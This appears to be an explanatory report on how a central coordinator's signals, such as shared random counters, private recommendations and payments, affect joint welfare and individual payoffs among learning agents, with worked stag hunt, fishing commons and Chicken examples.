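# How a coordinator that signals every learning agent changes joint outcomes and individual payoffs

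## What it means for a coordinator to signal every learning agent

In game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, a coordinator is a central party that sends signals to a group of agents but does not choose their actions. The signal may be a random number that everyone sees, a recommended action, information about the world, a payment or a tax. Examples of coordinators include a traffic service that suggests a route to every car on a road network and a marketplace that offers every seller's pricing program a bonus for certain behaviour. Learning agents change their behaviour in response to the payoffs they have received, so the coordinator affects the outcome through what they learn. Researchers judge these arrangements by the joint outcome and by what each agent gains or loses, and the joint outcome can improve while some agents lose.

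### Games, learning and regret

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same agents play over multiple rounds, so they can learn from earlier ones. An agent's payoff is its individual utility. The sum of all agents' payoffs is social welfare, the usual measure of a joint outcome.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes the position of a single learner. In each round it picks one of *k* actions, sees what every action would have paid, and collects the payoff of the one it picked. Regret compares its total with that of the best single action in hindsight, averaged over the *n* rounds:

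$$R = \max_{a} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl( u_t(a) - u_t(a_t) \bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the regret, $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action *a* in round *t*, and $a_t$ is the action the learner took in that round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. One standard method, exponential weights, raises the probability of actions that have had high payoffs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k / n}$, which is less than 0.02 per round for two actions and 10,000 rounds. Hartline calls the no-regret condition a lower bound on rationality, since an agent that made the best reply in every round would also meet it. Simple algorithms can meet it without modeling the other agents.

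A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. The definition doesn't require the outcome to be good for anyone. Suppose two drivers can each take a short road or a long one. The long road takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic, while the short road takes 20 minutes for one car and 40 minutes each for two. Both drivers take the short road, because switching alone would add five minutes to either one's trip. They spend 80 minutes in total, compared with 65 if they took different roads.

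The price of anarchy measures this loss. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, which for the two drivers is 80/65, or about 1.23. In congestion games where delay rises linearly with the number of users, the ratio never exceeds 2.5. The ratio also depends on what counts as an equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) points out that a broader definition can raise the ratio but never lower it.

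### A stag hunt with numbers

The two drivers' game has only one equilibrium. Many games have several, so the outcome depends on which one the learners reach. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. These payoffs come from *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021). The first number in each cell is hunter A's payoff and the second is hunter B's.

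| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, −10 | 1, 1 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, with social welfare of 8 and 2 respectively. Each hunter is worse off when both hunt hare, but a hunter who switches to stag alone gets −10. Minimizing regret would not move them to stag either, because hare is the best fixed action against a partner who always hunts hare, so a pair getting 1 each already has no regret.

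Learners are likely to get stuck hunting hare in this game. If A expects B to hunt stag with probability *p*, stag is worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) to A and hare is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so stag is better only when *p* is above 11/12. Suppose both hunters learn by policy gradient, a method that nudges the probability of each action in whichever direction raises expected payoff. If both start with a probability of hunting stag below 11/12, both shift towards hare, and each one's shift strengthens the other's. With starting probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one hunter starts above 11/12 is 1 − (11/12)², or about 16%. This is the upper bound that a theorem of Tang and colleagues gives for reaching the stag equilibrium in this game. If the penalty is −100 instead of −10, the bound falls to about 2%. Tang and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient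 algorithm, with penalties from −5 to −100, and it rarely reached the stag equilibrium, doing so less often as the penalty grew.

Other versions of the stag hunt give similar results. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) plots no-regret learners from four starting points in one variant, and only the pair that starts close to the better equilibrium reaches it. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), two agents move around an eight-by-eight grid and must step on the stag at the same moment. Pairs that trained independently did not learn to hunt the stag together in any run.

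The bad outcome is possible, and likely in harsh versions of the game, but it isn't inevitable. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), all the baseline pairs of learners settled on stag, while pairs of another type settled on hare. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses a game with payoffs of 4 each for stag, 2 for hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. The less risk-averse learners reached stag, with team returns near 60, and the most risk-averse settled on hare, with returns near 20. In both of these games, stag is the better choice if the partner hunts it more than half the time, a much lower threshold than 11/12. Caution did have a benefit in the second game, because the cautious learners' returns held up when the experimenters made the partner erratic, while the stag hunters' returns fell sharply.

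This limits what the price of anarchy can predict. In the stag hunt, the worse equilibrium attracts learners, but Piliouras and colleagues show that in standard congestion games, learners from almost every starting point can move away from the equilibria that set the ratio. The ratio can also understate the inefficiency. In congestion games with very many users, agents that react strongly to delays may never settle, and their average delay can be 2^*p* times the optimum, where *p* is the degree of the polynomial that describes the delays, while the classical bound grows more slowly than *p*.

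### Why independent learners face a moving target

Under independent learning, each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of its environment. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the simplest version, independent Q-learning. Each agent keeps its own estimates of what each action is worth in each situation and, after every step, moves the relevant estimate slightly towards what it just experienced. These estimates converge under mild conditions when a single agent learns in a fixed environment. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes as the others learn, so "the learning target moves", as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) put it in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*.

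In the stag hunt, for example, stag averages 3.3 and hare 2.9 against a partner who hunts stag 95% of the time. If the partner's rate falls to 80%, stag averages 1.2 and hare 2.6. The payoff table hasn't changed, but hare is now the best action, while A's earlier experience still favors stag. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, add that the problem worsens as agents know less about each other's policies.

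Experimentation alone can cause the trouble. Learning algorithms usually take some actions at random to learn their payoffs. Suppose B intends to hunt stag but picks at random in one round out of five. B then hunts hare in a tenth of all rounds, which lowers *p* to 0.9, just below the threshold, and A does better with hare (2.8 against 2.6). A coordinator that makes the agents more predictable to one another might therefore help even if it knows no more about the game than they do.

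### Three forms of guidance

In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a group of learners can come to coordinate.

- **Self-organisation.** The agents coordinate from their own observations, with no external mechanism. An agent that wants a particular outcome has to influence the others through its own behaviour. In the stag hunt, A would have to keep turning up for the stag, at −10 a time, until B caught on.
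- **Global intervention.** An external coordinator sends explicit guidance to all agents at once, and usually affects their payoffs as well. A horn that both hunters hear is an example, and so is a bonus that both can earn.
- **Targeted intervention.** The guidance goes to one agent, whose changed behaviour then influences the rest. The coordinator would talk to A, or pay A, and leave B to adapt.

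Liu and colleagues represent each form of guidance as an influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agents' decisions, their utilities and the signal, labelled *Z*. They also use these graphs to analyse which learning methods should work under each form. Signalling every learning agent is what they call global intervention.

### Two routes by which a signal acts

In the diagram for global intervention, arrows run from *Z* to the agents' decisions and usually also to their utilities. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the signal when it chooses, and an arrow into a utility means that the signal changes what the agent earns. A coordinator can affect agents in both ways, but since the arrows into utilities are not always present, it may well rely only on what the agents know.

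In the stag hunt, a coordinator using the information route sounds a horn on some mornings and leaves the payoff table unchanged. The horn can matter only by changing how likely each hunter thinks the other is to hunt stag, and it has to push that estimate above 11/12. Agents that learn from payoffs need experience before the horn can do this. A has to learn the payoff from stag on horn mornings separately from the payoff on other mornings, and the two will differ only if B also behaves differently when the horn sounds. If B ignores the horn, A will learn to ignore it too. News about the world, such as that the hares have left the valley, is useful to a hunter whatever the other hunter does.

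A coordinator that works through payoffs changes the payoff table. Suppose it promises 12 to anyone who hunts stag alone. The −10 becomes 2, and stag is now the better choice whether the partner hunts stag (4 against 3) or hare (2 against 1). Each hunter can learn this from its own payoffs, without guessing how the other interprets the promise. Once both hunt stag, the coordinator pays nothing, but it may pay a lot before then. Any payment or tax therefore needs to be reported separately from the payoffs of the game itself, since a hunter who ends up with 2 after receiving 12 still got −10 from the hunt.

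Many schemes use both routes. Zhang and colleagues study a central party that watches the agents play, recommends actions to them and pays them based on what they did. They call it a mediator, but this report calls it a coordinator because the agents still choose their own actions.

### Whether the group gains and whether each agent gains

In a team-reward setting, all agents receive the same reward, so the coordinator's effect on the joint outcome is also its effect on each agent's payoff. When each agent has its own payoff, these effects can differ.

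In the example of the two drivers, a coordinator that sends one of them to the long road cuts the total from 80 minutes to 65. The driver who stays on the short road saves 20 minutes, but the other loses five and so has a reason to disregard the advice. If the coordinator alternates between them, each averages 32.5 minutes and both are better off over time, although on any given day the one sent the long way would still save five minutes by refusing. (Recommendations form a correlated equilibrium when each agent does best to follow its own, provided the others follow theirs.) Measuring only social welfare would miss these individual losses and incentives to refuse. In the extreme case of a fully competitive game, the payoffs always add up to the same constant, so no information can raise social welfare, and one agent's gain is always a loss to the rest.

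One way to address the problem is to give every agent the team reward. If both drivers are scored on their combined time, one of them should take the long road, because the total is then 65 minutes instead of 80. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe the same shift in a foraging task. Two agents with a shared reward do best to divide the resources and finish quickly, whereas an agent with its own reward may go first for the items near its rival, even though the whole job then takes longer. But a shared reward is harder to learn from. In another of their examples, one agent wrongly walks away from a resource just as its teammate collects one elsewhere. The team reward rises anyway, so the first agent learns to walk away. A team reward is also not always possible, because drivers and sellers have their own interests, which no designer assigned to them.

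### Signalling, controlling and training

A coordinator differs from a controller, which chooses every agent's action itself. In Amato's account of centralised control, the controller keeps track of what all the agents have seen and done and picks the joint action, which the agents carry out. A controller solves the stag hunt by selecting stag for both agents. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, commands all its units in this way. Central control becomes harder as the number of agents grows, because *N* agents with ten actions each have 10^*N* joint actions. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that "centralised training and execution" can mean either a central process that controls every agent or one that only shares information with agents that keep their autonomy.

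In centralised training with decentralised execution, the dominant approach to cooperative learning, a central component helps the agents only while they learn, whereas a coordinator in the sense used here can also signal while they act. The central component is often a critic, which has access to the full state of the world and everyone's actions and estimates how good they are. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic "is removed or ignored at execution time", and each agent then acts on its own observations. Liu and colleagues treat central training and signalling during execution as independent choices, so designers can train a coordinator and its agents centrally and still have it send signals after deployment. Amato points out that the Multi-Agent Transformer, which picks actions one agent at a time, is often treated as decentralised at execution, although each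 agent needs the choices of the agents before it.

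## A shared signal that carries no information

The simplest signal a coordinator can send has no content. It might be the date, a repeating counter or a random number that every agent sees. It doesn't recommend an action or change payoffs, but it can still improve the outcome because agents can coordinate by conditioning their actions on it.

### Taking turns

Suppose two agents share a resource, and each day an agent earns a reward of 1 if it alone uses the resource and 0 otherwise. If each agent flips its own coin every day to decide whether to use it, each is the only user a quarter of the time and averages 0.25. If A uses it on odd days and B on even days, each averages 0.5.

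No pair of independent policies does as well for both agents. If A uses the resource with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, A averages *p*(1 − *q*) and B averages *q*(1 − *p*). The product of these payoffs is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/16, so they can't both exceed 0.25. Independent agents avoid all waste only if one always uses the resource and the other never does. The coin flips also aren't stable, because an agent whose partner uses the resource half the time can raise its average from 0.25 to 0.5 by using it every day. If both agents use it every day, neither gets anything.

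Turn-taking is only barely stable. An agent gets nothing on its off day whether it waits or tries to take the other agent's turn, so it neither gains nor loses by breaking the pattern. If a clash gave each agent a payoff of −0.1, waiting would be strictly better as long as the other agent missed fewer than one in eleven of its own turns.

Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of a joint policy with a shared signal:

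$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{x} q(x) \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid x, h_i)$$

Here $x$ is the signal, $q(x)$ is its probability, $h_i$ is what agent *i* has itself observed and done, and $a_i$ is its action. Given the signal, the agents act independently. Their actions become correlated because they all switch policy when the signal changes.

The formula also implies that the joint policy, as a mixture of independent policies, can't have higher expected social welfare than the best policy in the mixture. In the resource game, turn-taking gives a total of 1, but so does letting A use the resource every day. The signal lets the agents split that total evenly. For single-round team games without communication, Gardiner and colleagues note that some deterministic strategy is always optimal. A shared signal has to be useful in other ways, such as by dividing the gains, helping learners find a good arrangement,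 or making a team harder for its opponents to predict.

### Matching a central controller

*Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) compares agents that receive a shared signal with a central controller that picks every action. Its example is a junction where two cars can each go or stop. A controller can send car A through half the time and car B the other half, so that they never crash or both stop. Two cars that choose independently can't do this, but they can if both watch a police officer whose pose depends on the time.

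Chen and colleagues prove that signalled agents can carry out every joint policy open to the controller. They give each joint action its own share of the signal values, equal to the probability that the controller would choose it. When a value comes up, each agent plays its part in the matching joint action. This requires that all agents see the same signal and the same full state of the world, that each responds to that combination with one definite action, and that there are enough signal values to cover the joint actions in use. A good policy usually needs only a few joint actions, even in a large group with many available, so the last condition is usually not demanding.

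Seeing the full state is the more restrictive condition. Gardiner and colleagues show that when each agent sees only its own observations, a shared signal gives the agents strictly fewer joint policies than a controller has. In the resource game, suppose only A knows it has no use for the resource today. A controller with access to A's information would give B the day, but under the odd-even rule the resource may go unused. Gardiner and colleagues also study two routers that send customers to servers, where neither router knows how long the other's customers will take. Even the best policy with a shared random signal leaves customers waiting longer than they would if the routers could communicate.

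A richer set of possible policies is no help if the agents ignore the signal. Early in training it has no connection with reward, so they can easily learn to treat it as noise. Signal Instructed Coordination, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, counters this with an extra term in the training objective. At the start of each episode, the method draws a vector of random numbers and gives it to every agent as an additional input. During training, a central network learns to reconstruct the vector from the state and the agents' behaviour, and the agents earn more when it succeeds:

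$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q - \alpha L_I\,\bigr], \qquad L_I = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log U(z \mid s, a)\bigr]$$

In this objective, $Q$ is the critic's estimate of the team's return, $z$ is the signal, $s$ is the state, $a$ is the joint action, $U$ is the central network's estimate of how likely the signal is given the state and joint action, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra term. Reducing $L_I$ raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the signal and the joint action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each agent therefore learns a consistent response to each signal, which makes its actions easier for its teammates to predict.

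The clearest demonstration is a version of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Each player chooses "access" or "yield", and the pair of choices determines the team's move. Three of the four pairs stand for rock, paper and scissors. The fourth, when both players choose access, is a weak move called "well". A team should play the first three equally often and never play well. Teammates who choose independently can't do this, because if each sometimes chooses access, both sometimes will. After training with the signal, the teams split the possible signals into three zones of roughly equal size, one for each good move. In a four-round version, a team with the signal beat a team of independent learners on average.

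The results are weaker in a predator-prey game, where slow predators chase fast prey around obstacles. Chen and colleagues added the signal to MADDPG, a standard algorithm that uses central critics during training. With two predators and two prey, the predators' score against ordinary MADDPG prey rose from 3.07 to 3.32, a difference smaller than the spread across the ten random seeds. With the signal but without the extra term, the score was 3.14. When they added the signal to another algorithm, COMA, the predators did worse against two of the four types of prey in the two-against-two game and slightly better against the other two. In the four-against-four game, they did better against all four. MADDPG predators gained more from the signal in 10,000 games from one fixed starting position, making 3,806 catches with it and 3,068 without it. The signal seems to help most when uncoordinated randomness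 lowers the score as sharply as it does in the rock-paper-scissors game.

### Fishing by the calendar

Chen and colleagues' agents share a team reward and train with a central critic. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) study a harder case, in which each agent learns alone and keeps its own earnings. Their agents fish from a common stock. Overfishing now leaves less for everyone later, but each agent bears only part of that loss.

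The fish population follows a model from fisheries economics. Left alone, the stock settles at a natural level $S$. If the stock at step *t* is $s_t$ and the agents' total effort is $E_t$, the catch $H_t$ and the next stock are:

$$H_t = \min\!\Bigl(s_t,\; \frac{s_t}{2S}\,E_t\Bigr), \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t - H_t)\, e^{\,r\,(1 - (s_t - H_t)/S)}$$

The growth rate $r$ is 1 in most of the experiments. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and the agents divide the catch in proportion to effort. Full effort brings in half a unit when the stock is at its natural level, but only a quarter when the stock is half that size. A group therefore earns most by keeping fish plentiful, and can still earn little if it only avoids extinction.

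Danassis and colleagues trained groups of 2 to 64 agents with PPO. Each agent had its own small neural network and saw only its last effort, its last reward and the signal. It didn't see the fish stock, the other agents or how many there were. The signal was a counter that started at a random value in each episode and cycled through a fixed set of values, usually as many as there were agents. In the comparison runs, the counter never changed. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps and ended early if the fish ran out. The researchers repeated every setting eight times.

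They varied scarcity by scaling the natural stock. At a stock level of 1, the fish can just survive everyone fishing at full effort, but below about 0.63, that wipes them out in a single step. These are some of the results.

| Agents | Stock level | Welfare without signal | Welfare with signal | Steps survived without signal | Steps survived with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 122 | 112 | 500 | 500 |
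| 8 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 160 | 11 | 491 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 175 | 216 | 500 | 500 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1,046 | 1,051 | 500 | 500 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 30 | 33 | 3 | 7 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 297 | 5,351 | 500 | 500 |

Across groups of 8 to 64 agents, the signal raised social welfare by 258% on average and by 3,306% at most. The maximum comes from the second row of the table, where the agents without a signal wiped out the fish almost at once. A few such cases pull the average far above the median, which is about 19% over the same 44 settings. The signal also widened the range of stock levels at which the agents could fish sustainably, by 46% on average. At stock levels up to 1, training with the signal converged 13% faster on average and 53% faster at best.

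The last row shows that the signal can raise earnings even when there is no collapse to prevent. Both groups of 64 lasted all 500 steps, but the group with the signal earned 18 times as much. Without it, all 64 agents fished at or near full effort, which at this stock level keeps the fish close to extinction. By the model's equations, cutting everyone's effort by only a tenth would let the stock settle at 37% of its natural level.

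#### Turns, rest periods and fairness

In one run with four agents and a four-value counter, agents 1 and 3 fished on the first and third values, and agents 2 and 4 fished on the second and fourth. In the same setting without the signal, every agent fished at every step at about 40% effort. Turn-taking raised welfare by only 4% in this setting, which could be chance. It made more difference in larger groups, where it is harder for all the agents to learn moderation at the same time.

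When two agents shared a three-value counter, they took turns fishing on the first two values and both rested on the third. This rest gave the fish time to recover. Danassis and colleagues prove that the best policy for a single owner who knows the stock is to switch between maximum effort and none, which the agents' pattern resembles.

Longer counters generally raised welfare more. For 32 agents, a 16-value counter raised it by 263% on average over three levels of scarcity, and a 48-value counter raised it by 474%. Counters of 23 and 41 values also worked, although neither number divides evenly among 32 agents, so whoever provides the signal doesn't need to know how many agents there are.

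The gains were spread evenly. Danassis and colleagues measured fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when everyone earns the same, and it stayed above 0.97 with and without the signal. In the case with the largest percentage gain, the average agent's earnings rose from about 0.6 to 20. However, all the agents had the same abilities and costs, so the experiment doesn't test whether turn-taking would stay fair between unequal agents, such as a trawler and a rowing boat.

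#### Where the signal did not help

The signal made little difference when fish were plentiful. For 8 and 16 agents, the welfare gain fell below 10% once the stock level passed 1, and above that level training was 14% slower on average with the signal. With 64 agents, a faster-growing stock and a stock level of 1.2, the signal lowered welfare by 7%. It also lowered welfare by 5% to 9% for pairs of agents in two of the scarcer settings. Some stocks were too small for the agents to sustain with or without the signal.

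The learning algorithm also mattered. With DDPG, another deep reinforcement learning algorithm, Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable policies in any setting, with or without the signal. They suspect PPO succeeded because it limits how far a policy can change in one update, which prevents sudden overfishing.

A coordinator can supply this signal by broadcasting a counter, but agents with synchronised clocks could do without one. The counter stands in for a date or a season, which fishing boats can observe for themselves. Human groups already coordinate this way, for example when shepherds graze a shared pasture on different days of the week. The agents also worked out the meaning of each value on their own, so the experiment is close to self-organisation. A coordinator is more useful where the agents have no common clock, or where they need random numbers that opponents can't foresee.

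### Measuring whether agents use the signal

Higher welfare is only indirect evidence that agents are using a signal. To measure its use directly, Danassis and colleagues adapted a metric called the causal influence of communication. They gave each trained agent 100 randomly generated observations, paired each one with every value of the counter, and sampled 100 actions for each pair. They then calculated the mutual information between the signal $g$ and the action $a$:

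$$I(g; a) = \sum_{g,\,a} p(g,a)\,\log \frac{p(g,a)}{p(g)\,p(a)}$$

This is zero for an agent that behaves the same way whatever the signal. For an agent in the resource game that uses the resource on odd days and waits on even ones, it is one bit, the most a two-valued signal allows.

In the groups of eight, the measure was 0.04 at a stock level of 0.2, where the fish died out regardless. It rose to 1.01 at 0.4, the lowest level at which the agents could keep fishing, and fell to 0.10 at 1.2. The agents relied on the signal most when coordination was difficult but possible. The decline at higher stock levels was less clear in the largest groups, and with 64 agents the measure was still 0.30 at the highest level.

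A high value doesn't mean the agents use the signal well. If both agents in the resource game go on odd days and wait on even ones, each has a value of one bit, but neither earns anything. The extra term in Signal Instructed Coordination has the same weakness, because it rewards a recognisable response to the signal, and only the team's reward favours a good one.

### When the agents are copies

In both studies, each agent had its own network, so different agents could learn different responses to the same signal. Many systems instead run copies of a single policy. If the copies also have identical observations, "go on odd days" means the same thing to all of them, so a common signal can't assign them different roles.

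*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) tests this with a game that pays two agents only if they choose different actions. Identical copies trained with standard methods succeeded half the time when they sampled their actions at random, and never when each took its most likely action. When every agent drew its own random number and broadcast it, the copies could rank themselves by number and choose their actions accordingly, and they succeeded every time. The numbers contain no information about the world, but they differ between agents. If each of two agents draws *k* random bits, the chance that the strings differ is 1 − 2^−*k*, or 99.9% for ten bits. The Multi-Agent Transformer also solved the game by using a fixed order of play, but someone has to supply that order.

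Learning to use the numbers was also difficult. With five agents and five actions, the agents earn nothing unless all five choose different actions, which happens by chance in fewer than 4% of rounds. Training failed in this version, even with additional rewards to guide it. In a food-gathering task, the agents didn't need the numbers because their different positions were enough to tell them apart.

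Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, train agents on recordings of past group behaviour, which may contain several good patterns. In recordings of two robots meeting in a corridor, for instance, both robots might sometimes pass on the left and sometimes both on the right. Agents that imitate these recordings independently may mix the patterns and collide. In one variant of the method, all the agents read the same random signal and use it to choose which pattern to follow. Agents with separate policies can then reproduce correlated behaviour, including patterns in which they choose different actions, without exchanging observations or actions.

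Language models also tend to find matching easier than differing. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of 13 models in single-round games with no communication or shared signal, and told each copy only that the others were running the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Copies often did well when they had to choose the same action. When they had to choose different ones, several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5, while the two larger commercial models did far better. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of an external signal or player number that copies could use to choose differently. They didn't test either fix, but the results of Patil and colleagues suggest that a date alone would not be enough, because exact copies would also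 need a way to tell themselves apart.

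## Recommended actions and when agents obey them

A coordinator can also privately tell each agent which action to take. Private recommendations let identical copies of one policy take different roles, because each copy gets a different input. But when agents have their own payoffs, an agent has reason to follow its recommendation only if no other action would give it a higher payoff.

### Correlated equilibrium and the obedience constraint

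*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the correlated equilibrium. Agents observe a random event that does not itself affect their payoffs, such as the draw of a card, and each may see a different part of it. They are in a correlated equilibrium if each agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it sees is a best response to the others' rules.

In *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a review that borrows Aumann's title, Forges and Ray (2024) explain that recommendations can reproduce any such arrangement. A coordinator can make the same draw, work out what each agent would have done, and tell each agent only its own action. Each agent then knows no more than it did under the original arrangement, so if it had no reason to change its action there, it has no reason to disobey the recommendation.

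Suppose the coordinator announces a probability $p(a)$ for every joint action $a$, draws one, and privately tells each agent its own part. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent *i*, every action $a_i$ it might hear and every alternative $b_i$:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\,\bigr] \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is what the coordinator recommends to the others, and $u_i$ is agent *i*'s payoff. Under this condition, called the obedience constraint, agent *i* expects no gain from switching to $b_i$ whenever it hears $a_i$, provided that everyone else obeys. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies it. The constraints are linear in the probabilities, so a coordinator that knows the payoffs can use linear programming to find the scheme with the highest social welfare among those that agents would obey.

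Ignoring the coordinator can also be stable, because an agent does best to ignore it if the others do so and play a Nash equilibrium. Agents also need to agree on the probabilities. Aumann (1987) showed in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that agents reach a correlated equilibrium without any coordinator if they start from the same beliefs about random events and it is common knowledge that each maximizes its expected payoff. Critics doubt that agents would share such beliefs. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) note in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that a coordinator avoids this problem by announcing its probabilities.

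### A game of Chicken

Two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge, and each can yield or go. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two Nash equilibria, one driver goes and the other yields. In a third, both choose at random. If B yields with probability *q*, A averages 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) by yielding and 7*q* by going, so A is indifferent when *q* is 2/3. When both drivers yield with that probability, each averages 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash in one round out of nine.

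A coordinator could flip a coin in public to decide who goes. Nobody crashes, and neither driver gains by disobeying, but each averages only 4.5. The coin flip does slightly worse than the random equilibrium because the drivers never both yield, the outcome with the highest total payoff.

Private recommendations do better. The coordinator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only its own action. If both obey, each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. To check the obedience constraints, take A's position:

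- If A hears "go", B must have heard "yield". Going pays 7 and yielding pays 6.
- If A hears "yield", B is equally likely to have heard either word. Yielding averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going averages (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

A therefore obeys in both cases, and so does B, since the game is symmetric. A driver told to yield obeys because the other car might be coming. If the coordinator broadcasts both recommendations, that uncertainty disappears. When both drivers are told to yield, each knows the other will stop and can get 7 instead of 6 by going, but if both go, they crash.

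The same limit applies to all public signals. Once everyone has seen the signal, no agent knows anything that the others don't, so what they do next has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game. Over time their payoffs are an average of Nash payoffs, and the highest average that gives both players the same payoff in this game is 14/3. Aumann's original example gives each player a third action, which stops the one-sided outcomes from being equilibria. No Nash equilibrium then gives either player more than 14/3, while the private scheme still gives both 5.

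If the coordinator always privately recommended that both drivers yield, each would get 6 if both obeyed, but neither would. The best it can do is recommend this outcome half the time and each one-sided outcome a quarter of the time. Each driver then averages 5.25, and one who hears "yield" is exactly indifferent between obeying and disobeying. At the other extreme, the coordinator could recommend a crash a fifth of the time and each one-sided outcome two fifths of the time. This also satisfies every obedience constraint, but each driver averages only 3.6, and social welfare is lower than in any of the three Nash equilibria.

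Privacy matters here because the drivers' interests conflict. In Chen and colleagues' team-reward setting, a public signal is enough because an agent can't gain at its teammates' expense by knowing what they will do. Recommendations add nothing in some other games. Forges and Ray list fully competitive two-player games and a standard model of competing firms whose only correlated equilibrium is its Nash equilibrium.

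### What learners reach without a coordinator

Some learning algorithms arrive at correlated equilibria on their own. Which kind they reach depends on the regret they minimize. The regret defined earlier compares an agent's total payoff with that of one fixed action. Conditional regret asks a more detailed question, namely how much the agent would have gained by playing *b* in just those rounds where it played *a*:

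$$R(a,b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t:\,a_t = a} \bigl(u_t(b) - u_t(a)\bigr)$$

If a coordinator picks a past round at random and privately tells each agent to repeat its action from that round, the conditional regret $R(a,b)$ is what an agent would gain by playing *b* whenever it is told to play *a*. When no agent has positive conditional regret, the record of play satisfies every obedience constraint.

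*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) turns this into an algorithm called regret matching. An agent switches from its current action to another with probability proportional to its regret for not having used that other action. If all agents do this, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Their *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a version for agents that know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received.

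Learners that minimize only ordinary regret reach the coarse correlated equilibria, a larger set than the correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent decides whether to accept the coordinator's scheme before hearing a recommendation, and an agent that declines must choose an action without one. The two sets are the same when every agent has two actions, as in Chicken, but they can differ with three. Forges and Ray describe a three-action game whose only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3. A coarse correlated equilibrium pays each player 4, although some players would want to break their commitment after hearing their recommended action.

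Neither kind of learning selects a good equilibrium. Both guarantees concern the whole set, which includes the scheme that pays 3.6 in Chicken and the worse equilibrium in the stag hunt. A coordinator can choose among the equilibria, which learning alone doesn't do. (Zhang and colleagues prove that even a coordinator that can pay the agents sometimes needs to give advice as well.)

### Teaching learners to listen

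A scheme that satisfies the obedience constraints can still fail with learning agents, because they have to learn that obeying benefits them. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) study a sender and a receiver that learn at the same time, where the sender knows something about the world that the receiver doesn't. Early in training, the sender's messages are mostly random, so the receiver learns to ignore them, and the sender then has no incentive to make them informative. Lin and colleagues argue that exact recommendations make this worse. With only one possible message per action, the receiver tends either to obey all messages or to ignore them all, and occasional bad advice makes it more likely to ignore them all. They therefore allow a richer set of messages, which the receiver can interpret for itself.

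The coordinator may have to learn too, since checking the obedience constraints requires knowing everyone's payoffs. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) considers a coordinator that knows which actions are available but sees only what the agents do after each recommendation. In each round, it announces the probabilities of its recommendations and then sends them privately. Its regret is the agents' total expected gain from departing from those recommendations.

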